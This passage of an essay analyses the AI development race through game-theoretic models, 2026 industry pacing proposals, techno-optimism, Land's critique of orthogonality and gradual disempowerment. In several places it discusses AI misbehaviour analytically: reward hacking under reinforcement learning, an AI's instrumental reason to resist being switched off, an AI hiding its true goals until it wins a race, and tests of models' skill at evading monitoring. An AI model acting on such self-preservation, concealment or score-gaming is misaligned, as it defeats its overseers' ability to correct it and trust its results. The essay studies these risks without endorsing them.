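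An agreement is also less likely to hold when more companies are part of it. If each company has a 95 percent chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90 percent with two companies and about 60 percent with ten.

### How careful the winner would be

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that somebody will build a powerful AI and ask how much risk the winner will have taken with safety.

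In their model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

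Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

with 1 as the maximum. If μ is 2 and e is 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. Each of the five has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by being reckless. Halving the enmity reduces the risk for five teams from 60 to 20 percent.

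Knowing more makes things worse. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes less care over safety because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from a close race. The second-best team can overtake the leader by being less careful, so the leader lowers its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk. A leader that is ahead by Δ chooses s = Δ/e, where s is the probability of avoiding disaster and e is the level of enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

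More teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Some of the model's assumptions are harsh. Few AI company leaders would call a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe, and precautions can help a company win if customers avoid unreliable products. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out regulators, small accidents that might warn people, and the option of not building the AI. Their model shows how a race can make people reckless, but it can't show that someone has to build the AI.

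### What the race is buying

The companies are spending as if they were in a race. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year. That is still very fast, but slower than in 2023, when growth was roughly sixfold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's list of the ways one company has joined the race, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing.

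Much of the money is borrowed. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. If the AI company runs into trouble, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer.

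Debt also makes it harder to stop. A company that has promised to repay bondholders out of future AI profits can't easily pause for a year, even if its managers want to. In the two-company game, a company with this debt would lose money by holding back.

### Would a crash stop it?

If investors lost faith in those profits, they could suddenly slow the industry, which no government has managed to do. Suppose sales of computing power fell by three-quarters and stayed there for two years before growing again at the old pace. The fall would undo two doublings, or 18 months of growth. Together with the two flat years, that would leave chip supply three and a half years behind its earlier trend.

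Earlier crashes delayed technologies without ending them. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and many telecommunications companies failed, but people kept using the internet, and later companies could cheaply use the cables the failed ones had laid. An AI crash would leave less behind, since chips go out of date within a few years. But the published research and most of the researchers would remain, and bankrupt companies would sell their computers cheaply to the survivors.

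After the market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, AI funding was scarce for years, and researchers made slow progress until it returned. A crash today would probably also delay superintelligence by years. It would prevent superintelligence permanently only if investors and governments never again thought smarter machines were worth paying for.

A crash could have other lasting effects. It would leave fewer companies in the race, which makes the winner more careful in most versions of Armstrong's model. Legislators could also use the delay to pass rules while the industry was too weak to resist them. Governments might instead decide that AI was too important to leave to investors and fund it themselves.

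### Technologies that people held back

People have sometimes turned down technologies that offered real gains. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, and no country has pursued human cloning. Barnett and colleagues give these cases little weight because coal and gas could replace nuclear power at a similar cost, and a human cloning program would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think restraint fails when a technology offers large, quick gains that nothing else can provide. In the early nineteenth century, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years.

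Drago replies that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because whenever people give up a technology, Mechanize can say that it wasn't decisive. Looking at technologies that governments considered decisive *before* they chose restraint avoids this problem.

Nuclear weapons have enormous military value, yet treaties, inspections and American protection have limited their spread for decades. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six and dismantled them, and Germany and Japan could build them but have not.

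But the first country to try did build the bomb, and this matters more for superintelligence, where a single builder may be enough. The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. The German program had made little progress, so the fear of a race was enough to produce the weapon without a close rival.

Countries may break a weapons ban if no one inspects them. Most major powers renounced biological weapons in a 1972 treaty that had no means of checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons program.

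Defenders of inevitability say that AI is harder to restrain than any of these, first because it is far more profitable, with customers in every industry and not just armies. This seems right, but its value depends on whether the owner can control it. A company or government would gain nothing from a superintelligence that disobeyed it, and if it understood this, it would have the same reason as everyone else not to build one.

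They also say that AI is harder to monitor, which is only partly true for now. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city, and the most advanced chips come mostly from one manufacturer in Taiwan, which relies on machines from a single Dutch company. Inspectors could track both the data centers and the chips, and inspectors of uranium enrichment have often had less evidence to work with.

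Monitoring will get harder, though, because software keeps improving. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds a year, as economists have estimated, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects. The cost of enriching uranium has never fallen nearly that fast.

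### What governments do to the race

Governments paid for some of the technology that companies are now racing to improve. Drago notes that the Apollo program was an early and reliable customer for makers of integrated circuits. A Canadian public institute began supporting Geoffrey Hinton's neural network research group in 2004, when few companies were interested. Drago adds that OpenAI began as a nonprofit, funded by donors who did not expect a return. Companies now compete in a field that public money and philanthropy kept going, so at least the timing of today's race depended on choices that had little to do with profit.

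Governments can also slow down foreign competitors. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, but those companies could still rent computing power in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply Chinese companies with a significant amount of computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

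If that is accurate, one government can halve the pace of a leading laboratory in another country, which is evidence against the idea that nobody can steer technology. But the United States uses these controls to win the race, and they may increase what Armstrong calls enmity. They also give China a strong reason to make its own chips.

A more radical proposal is to change the economy that rewards racing. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, object to effective accelerationism mainly because of its "blind faith in markets". They want countries to stop pursuing economic growth for its own sake, treat AI as a shared resource and cap the economy's use of resources. A worldwide cap would slow AI down. But if only some countries adopted it, the others would gain an advantage, and Dafoe's argument applies to economic systems as much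 as to machines. Their proposal therefore depends on an international agreement just as much as direct regulation of AI does.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September 2026, some of the leading competitors began asking for limits on the race. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed. On September 29, Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on superintelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common standards* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it.

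On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise over time, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes Altman's summary: "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

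We would expect companies in a prisoner's dilemma to ask for a rule that binds them all, because each would be better off if everyone held back but none wants to do it alone. Altman and Brockman came close to making this argument when they wrote that shared standards are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

The companies' voluntary delays give some support to both sides. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and Amodei said that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. He also postponed the start of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks. Both companies lost time but stayed near the front, which should not be possible if any pause is fatal.

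But the pauses were short. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had dropped a promise that it would not go ahead with potentially dangerous models, whatever its rivals did. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company thought keeping the promise would not make the world safer if competitors carried on. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei made his first appeal while METR was documenting the company's own acceleration.

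Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company has given up. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training run or will see when it starts. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the news came out. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay, but investors clearly didn't punish the company for it.

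### Measuring the speed limit

An agreement like the one Altman and Brockman want needs something that every company can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Engineers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions.

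Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on December 4 by publishing loss figures for several generations of Claude. He argued that a limit on loss alone would miss too much. After a model has learned to predict text, reinforcement learning can make it much better at solving problems without changing its loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models:

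| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure. If they could not improve a model's predictions, they would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can train a model to get a high score in ways its makers did not intend.

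This is a serious problem for a limit based on perplexity alone, but Altman and Brockman had proposed using it alongside other evaluations. Perplexity also reveals some things that a count of chips would not. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers only models above that number. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but have improved a great deal since, so perplexity may be a better guide to the next few models than it was to the last few.

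Kaplan would rather combine several checks. Companies would test finished models for overall ability and for skill at evading monitoring, and would track how much AI speeds up their research. Outside auditors would work inside the laboratories, and a company would wait a while before using a new model to help build the next one. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that anyone can measure the frontier, though he preferred "pacing" to a pause.

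Publishing the figures lets competitors see where a company stands, as Pachocki acknowledged of OpenAI's numbers. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, public knowledge of a narrow lead makes the leader less careful. But companies can't enforce a limit on one another if nobody knows who has reached it. Auditors could reduce the problem by seeing the exact figures and announcing only whether a company is below the limit.

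Amodei has asked Congress to make every leading American laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor, a rule that would not depend on any single measure. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait of its own. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the company's standards far too low and thinks that by racing to set an example, it also encourages others to race.

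If a law required a 90-day wait for each new model, no American company would lose ground to another by waiting, but the law would not bind laboratories in China. An American company six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival could lose up to half of its lead during the first wait, and more with each new model. Congress might accept that loss for one generation of models, but it would be much harder to defend for several in a row unless China had also agreed to wait.

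## Whether competition would produce something worth wanting

The companies that asked for limits in 2026 were worried about where their race might end, but the investor Marc Andreessen expects it to end very well. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) reasons from the fact that nobody has to buy anything in a free market. A sale happens only if it leaves both buyer and seller better off, so companies get rich by being useful. Competition then drives prices down, which leaves customers with money for other things, and making those things creates jobs.

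Andreessen thinks this upward spiral has run for centuries and need never stop. He wants to put intelligence and energy into a feedback loop and drive both "to infinity". He would raise everyone on Earth to the energy use of rich countries, then multiply that by a thousand, and he thinks the world could easily hold 50 billion people. He believes AI could prevent many deaths from disease and car crashes, so he calls the deaths caused by delaying it "a form of murder".

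Andreessen can point to large improvements in health and income. In 1800, more than 40 percent of the world's children died before age five, and now fewer than 4 percent do. Average life expectancy was about 32 years in 1900 and is about 73 today. The World Bank estimates that the share of people in extreme poverty fell from around 40 percent in 1990 to around 10 percent. Much of that fall happened in China after its government let farmers and companies sell for profit. Andreessen argues that even a small loosening of control makes people richer quickly.

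But all of this happened in economies that also had sewers, public vaccination, schools and labor laws. Andreessen can say that markets paid for those things, which is largely true. Even so, markets and governments were working together, so we can't infer from the record what markets would do alone.

### Who gets the benefits

Andreessen's best statistic comes from William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. The other 98 percent goes to everyone else, mostly through lower prices. The 2 percent counts only profits above the normal return on investment, not all income from capital. This is a good answer to the claim that technology companies keep most of the gains. But the 98 percent reaches people because people are the customers. If companies and AI systems did most of the buying, they would get most of the benefit.

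People can be customers only if they have money, and most get it by working. Andreessen says that technology raises wages and cites 300 years of history as proof. He is right over the long run, but the economic historian Robert Allen found that between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 percent while real wages rose by only 12 percent.

Andreessen relies on comparative advantage to predict future employment. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still hires the assistant, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend practicing law. He concludes that free markets guarantee "high employment regardless of the level of technology".

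Comparative advantage keeps the typist employed because the lawyer's hours are limited. If a company can run an AI typist for $2 a day, nobody will pay a human typist much more than that for the same work. She still has a comparative advantage in something, but she can't live on what it pays. American farms, cities and armies once used about 26 million horses and mules. By 1960 about 3 million were left, because a horse could still pull a cart but its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed. Human workers would do better if chips stayed so scarce that their owners saved them for more valuable jobs. Whether people can earn a living therefore depends on the price of computing power, and comparative advantage alone can't guarantee a living wage.

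### Many AIs or one

Supporters of effective accelerationism also argue that competition would make AI safer. If a government or a single company controlled the only powerful AI, nobody could resist whoever gave it orders, and a mistake in its design would affect everyone at once. With many competing AIs, customers could abandon a bad one, defenders could use systems as good as the attackers', and one company could use its AI to look for faults in another's.

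This is a strong argument against a monopoly, but the safety of having many competing AIs depends on conditions that competition doesn't provide. The AIs must not all fail in the same way, but copies of one model may, like the 20 agents that bunched together in every run of Qian's game. Defense must also keep up with attack, which is difficult when an engineered virus needs to succeed only once.

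Above all, the AIs have to check one another on people's behalf. Two equally powerful AIs may keep each other from winning for years without protecting the people caught between them.

### Land's case for intelligence

Andreessen says that the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he took from Nick Land, "serves us". Land thinks the machine will serve only itself, and that it should.

Land builds on the work of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an AI the same few subordinate goals. An AI whose goal is to cure malaria can't do it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to protect itself. It also has reasons to gather resources, use them efficiently and think creatively. Most people who worry about AI regard these as instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else, but Land regards them as the only real goals.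 Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes the central sentence of Land's blog post "Against Orthogonality": "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value."

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. Sugar, for instance, gave our ancestors energy, and people now enjoy it for itself. Land thinks the same will happen to intelligence. Because intelligence helps with every other goal, he expects the agents that win in the end to be those that want more of it for its own sake.

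He is attacking the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky both defend. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that a brilliant mind with a pointless goal could exist. The strong form is that building one would be no harder than building any other equally intelligent mind, apart from the difficulty of the goal itself.

Yudkowsky supports this with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip people make. People would easily work out how to make enormous numbers of them. An AI that simply wanted paperclips could do the same reasoning without the money.

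The usual reply to Land, which Negarestani made with his example of oxygen, is that something can be useful for every goal without being a final goal. An AI that wanted paperclips would make itself smarter only as long as that led to more paperclips.

Land is probably right that instruments have become ends in natural history, but this doesn't support his conclusion. Evolution turned sugar, sex, friendship, status and a warm place to sleep into things people want for their own sake. If instruments regularly become ends, we should expect a great variety of ends, of which intelligence is just one.

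### The pill

Land has a better argument in another post, "Will-to-Think". Writers on AI safety had long used a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die, and an AI would presumably protect its goals in the same way. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways nobody can predict without taking it.

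The discussion under Jessica Taylor's *Book Review Xenosystems* quotes Land's *Will-to-Think* at length. Land imagines a pill that would greatly increase a person's intelligence but might change their values, and asks whether we trust anything "above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks that refusing the pill is self-defeating, because people who decline to think will lose to people who think. Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, says that she would take it.

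A commenter objects that Gandhi has other choices, such as looking for a pill with fewer side effects or first trying to work out what it means to preserve one's values. The story also differs from what AI companies are doing. Gandhi himself would at least become wiser, and his new values would grow out of his old ones. If a company builds a superintelligence, everyone else is like Gandhi's neighbors, who have to live with the effects of the pill he took.

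Land says it is hopeless to look outside nature for higher purposes, and he dismissed human concerns such as happiness as "monkey business". Malcolm Pollack, a conservative blogger, answers, "I'm with the monkeys." He argues that, by Land's own reasoning, there is no higher reason for anyone to prefer intelligence to human happiness, so he is free to choose happiness.

### A position in between

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the idea that all minds converge on one goal as they get smarter. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change what an agent wants without fully determining it.

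One of her arguments concerns consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a dollar for each swap, and after three swaps he is back where he started and $3 poorer. A smarter agent would notice this and fix its preferences, so becoming more intelligent would change its values. This counts against strong orthogonality, but it rules out only inconsistent goals, and wanting as many paperclips as possible is consistent.

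She also doubts that anyone can neatly separate an agent's values from its beliefs. Suppose one man puts the chance of rain at 50 percent and dislikes getting wet by 10 units, while another puts it at 25 percent and dislikes getting wet by 20. Each expects to lose 5 units by leaving his umbrella at home, so they behave identically, and nobody could tell from watching them who dislikes getting wet more. Since beliefs change as an agent learns, Taylor finds it hard to see how values could stay fixed. She considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency.

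Taylor's most persuasive argument is that agents describe their goals in terms of what they think exists. People who learn physics sometimes find that ideas like free will no longer seem to refer to anything, and then have to decide what their old values mean. A superintelligence might find "paperclip" a similarly clumsy idea. She knows of no satisfactory method for translating old values into a new picture of the world.

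Taylor very roughly guesses that the truth lies about 3 degrees from full convergence, on a scale where orthogonality would be 90, but she admits she doesn't know exactly what question this answers. In a comment, the philosopher and programmer Wei Dai points out that the practical difference is small. As long as superintelligences don't all end up with the same values, and people could accept only some of those values, it matters just as much which kind people build.

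### Would rivals weed out stupid goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted online in April 2026, gives Land's view a firmer basis in competition. The essay does not predict that superintelligence will be kind, and it accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist, but it argues that such a machine would be at a disadvantage. The machine would have to keep translating its idea of a paperclip into new terms as its understanding of physics improved, and refuse any improvement to its own motives, while fighting off rivals that had to do neither.

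The burden looks light, however. A company that makes paperclips has to know what a paperclip is, but its lawyers and power engineers can do their jobs without thinking about paperclips. An AI that wants paperclips in the long run also has every reason to behave during a race exactly like an AI that wants only intelligence, since it can start making paperclips after it has won. Competition rewards what agents do, so it can't easily select between agents that do the same things for different reasons.

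The essayist calls this possibility the crux and replies that even an AI without rivals would need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats. But this again shows that intelligence would be useful to the winner, which no one disputes.

A commenter wonders whether competition favors great intelligence. Ants have done extremely well without it, and huge numbers of simple programs that copied themselves and mutated quickly might overwhelm a few clever ones. The essayist replies that ants are not competing to rule the universe.

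To its credit, the essay lists evidence that would count against it. Its argument would be wrong if AI agents with narrow, fixed goals regularly beat agents that seek intelligence when the two compete in complicated environments. Researchers could run small versions of that contest now.

### When competition never ends

An agent that puts off its real goal until the race is over will never pursue it if the race never ends. Nick Bostrom considered this possibility in a 2004 paper, "The Future of Human Evolution", which describes two ways evolution might not lead to the higher and better forms of life that many people expect.

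In one scenario, people have copied their minds into computers and hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized programs that do it better. Eventually society is still enormously productive and technically brilliant, but nothing conscious remains to enjoy it. In the other, conscious beings survive but do nothing except work. Music, jokes and dancing take time, and people may have evolved a taste for them partly because they showed off health and talent. If a cheap, reliable test could measure the same qualities, performers would lose out to those who took the test and went back to work.

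Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made this worry famous in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which names the process after the demon in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each one's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm installs one, each earns $700. If one owner then switches his off, he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others soon do the same, until every farm is back to earning nothing.

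Real communities do better than this surprisingly often. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel Prize for documenting fishing villages and irrigation districts that had written and enforced their own rules, some for centuries. Most were small groups whose members could watch one another. AI companies are few enough to be watched, but the millions of companies that use AI would be harder to watch.

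Alexander agreed with Land that unchecked competition would eventually destroy everything people care about, but unlike Land, he wanted to prevent it. He hoped that humanity would build a superintelligence that shared human values and would permanently protect them from competition. Bostrom called for a similar but broader remedy, a "singleton", meaning any arrangement that can settle the most important questions for the whole world, from a world government to a set of global rules with effective enforcement.

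This is almost exactly what effective accelerationists fear, and with good reason, since a world authority with bad values might be impossible to remove. They propose permanent competition instead, which Alexander and Bostrom fear.

### The firm that builds a park

How quickly would competition get rid of everything except growth? Suppose that two equally large firms earn the same return on their capital. One reinvests the whole return. The other spends 5 percent of its return on a park for its town and reinvests the rest. If both earn 10 percent a year, the first grows by 10 percent and the second by 9.5 percent. After t years, the first is larger by a factor of

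(1.10 / 1.095)^t

The result depends heavily on how fast the economy grows:

| Return on capital | Time until the rival is twice as large | Time until the park firm has 1% of their joint capital |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 152 years | about 1,000 years |
| 100% a year | 27 years | 181 years |
| 100% a month | 27 months | 15 years |

At ordinary growth rates, the park firm is in little danger for many generations. If machine intelligence made the economy double every month, as Robin Hanson has suggested it might, the same small act of generosity would make the firm marginal within 15 years.

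Even then, the park firm would not be poor. Growing at 10 percent a year, it would have more than 8,000 times its original capital after a century. Falling behind would hurt it only if both firms needed the same scarce resources, such as land or electricity, and the larger firm could outbid it.

The example also depends on the park earning nothing. If the park attracted better staff and raised the firm's return from 10 percent to about 10.5, the firm would keep up. The example depends on the rules staying the same, too. If the government took 5 percent of both firms' returns to build parks, neither firm would gain on the other. But a country that did this would grow slightly more slowly than one that did not, so the same problem would arise between countries.

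The example's least realistic feature is that nobody ever takes money out. Real companies have owners who want to spend some of the profits. Apple has paid its shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars and is still one of the most valuable companies in the world. As long as humans own the companies, growth ultimately serves human consumption.

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo asked what would happen if this stopped being true. In a 2018 paper, "Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence", he imagined superintelligence arriving in an economy with few restraints on markets. Machines would outperform workers first, and eventually managers and investors too. Economic selection, the survival and copying of whatever earns more, would then favor firms that grew without serving anyone. He concluded that the rich have little reason to think they are safe, and hoped this would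 persuade them to support a different kind of economy.

Pueyo's story needs an explanation of how rich people would lose control of what they own. They have laws, lawyers and governments on their side, and would not give up their shares just because a machine was better at choosing investments.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of how people in general might lose control. This could happen without an AI uprising, even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks.

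Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people at all, even as badly as they do. Voting and shopping are part of the answer, but they think a more important reason is that economies and governments need people to function, a fact so familiar that people overlook it. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. A person can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers, from farmers to truck drivers, find it worth their while to supply it. They do so because she can pay, and she can pay because somebody needs her work.

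Governments depend on people too. They need taxes, so they have a reason to educate workers and keep them healthy. They need soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Even a dictator has to keep his security forces reasonably happy. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or other natural resources instead of from taxes on their people's work. Rulers who don't need the people's money can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and tend to listen less to everyone else.

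AI could remove institutions' dependence on people everywhere at once. Companies that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose to companies that didn't. Students would stop training for jobs that machines were about to take, which would make the machines more necessary. A government that taxed AI companies would no longer need a skilled population, and one with automated police would no longer need to recruit officers from the population.

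In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably but have less and less influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose nations have little say in how the continent is run. In the harsher version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities come to cost more than people can afford.

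A natural response is to use one institution to correct another, for instance by having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this moves the problem to the state, which would gain economic power over citizens because they would depend on it instead of supporting it. Andreessen, who agrees with them about very little, makes the same complaint, arguing that such an income would reduce people to "zoo animals" that the state farms. Kulveit and colleagues compare disempowered humans to cattle on an industrial farm. The two sides disagree about whether the market would keep offering people anything better.

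Rising wages would not settle that disagreement. Wages could rise for years even if Andreessen was wrong, and he would see the growth as proof that he was right. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues take from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow for some time as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

### Reasons to think people would keep control

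People who lose their jobs can still own capital. Imagine an economy that produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to the owners of capital. After automation it produces 1,000, but wages fall to 5 percent of the total, or 50. Workers without property are a little poorer in an economy ten times as rich. If a public fund owned a tenth of the capital, it would receive 95, more than enough to replace the 10 that workers lost. The owners of the rest would receive 855, so ownership would become a much more important political question than it is now.

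Ownership works only if the law protects it. Optimists can reasonably point to retired people, who still collect their pensions even though they produce very little and could not defend them by force. But pensioners also vote in large numbers and have working children who expect to be old one day. If nobody worked, the state would have fewer reasons to honor people's claims. Kulveit and colleagues also expect laws to become too complicated for people to understand without AI, which would make it harder for them to notice their rights shrinking.

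Norway is a more useful test of the worry about rentier states. It earns huge sums from oil and gas and has saved about $2 trillion in a public fund for a population of fewer than 6 million, yet it is one of the most democratic countries in the world. But Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969. Countries that found oil under a dictatorship have usually remained dictatorships. If AI follows the same pattern, people will need strong institutions before the money from AI arrives.

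Another objection is that companies need customers, and people without wages couldn't buy what the machines make. Other machines and companies could buy a great deal of it, though. A mine can sell copper to a chip factory, which sells chips to a data center, which designs better mines. This cycle could keep growing without any human customers. As long as people own the companies, they would probably take out some of the profits and spend them. No country currently lets an AI own property in its own name, and legislatures could keep that protection by leaving the law unchanged. But owners who let AI make all their decisions might legally own a company without having any real control over it.

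The most hopeful objection is that AI could work for people as well as against them. Someone with a loyal and very capable AI adviser could understand the tax code, find out how politicians had voted and join with millions of others with the same interests. If everyone had such an adviser, people might be better at defending themselves than they are today. This would largely solve the problem of laws and markets that nobody can understand, but it would do less for people's bargaining power. Even if every member of a union had an excellent lawyer, a strike couldn't win much from an employer who didn't need the workers.

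The evidence is mostly by analogy, because no society has ever run without human labor. But the argument doesn't require superintelligence to have strange goals, so someone can reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claims about paperclips and still take this argument seriously.

### Between haste and halt

Few people who share some of these worries want to stop technology altogether. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a compromise called d/acc in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralized" and "democratic". He agreed with Andreessen that technology has been very good for humanity and that delay does harm. But he thought people should choose which technologies to speed up, and favor those that make it easier to protect than to attack. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor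 air and software that is much harder to hack.

Markets tend to underpay for such things, because someone who filters the air in a station protects thousands of strangers who never pay him. Defensive acceleration therefore asks governments and donors to pay for much of it. In January 2025 Buterin also called for people who use, sell or develop AI to be legally liable for the harm it does. In case liability was not enough, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them each week. This would require rival states to agree, which the race makes difficult.

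Defensive technologies are often hard to identify. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, whether that is the software's owner or a thief. Defensive acceleration also assumes an attacker, so its products, such as vaccines and secure computers, don't help a person whose employer no longer needs her.

Public ownership addresses that problem more directly. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and a government could buy shares in AI companies on the same principle. To avoid the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, it could give the shares to citizens outright. A later government would then have to take the shares away, not just stop a payment. Legislatures would have to act while most voters still have jobs and can insist on it.

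Kulveit and colleagues want governments to begin by measuring the problem. Official statistics divide national income between labor and capital, and an AI system's earnings are counted as part of its owner's profits. The researchers propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately, along with the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.
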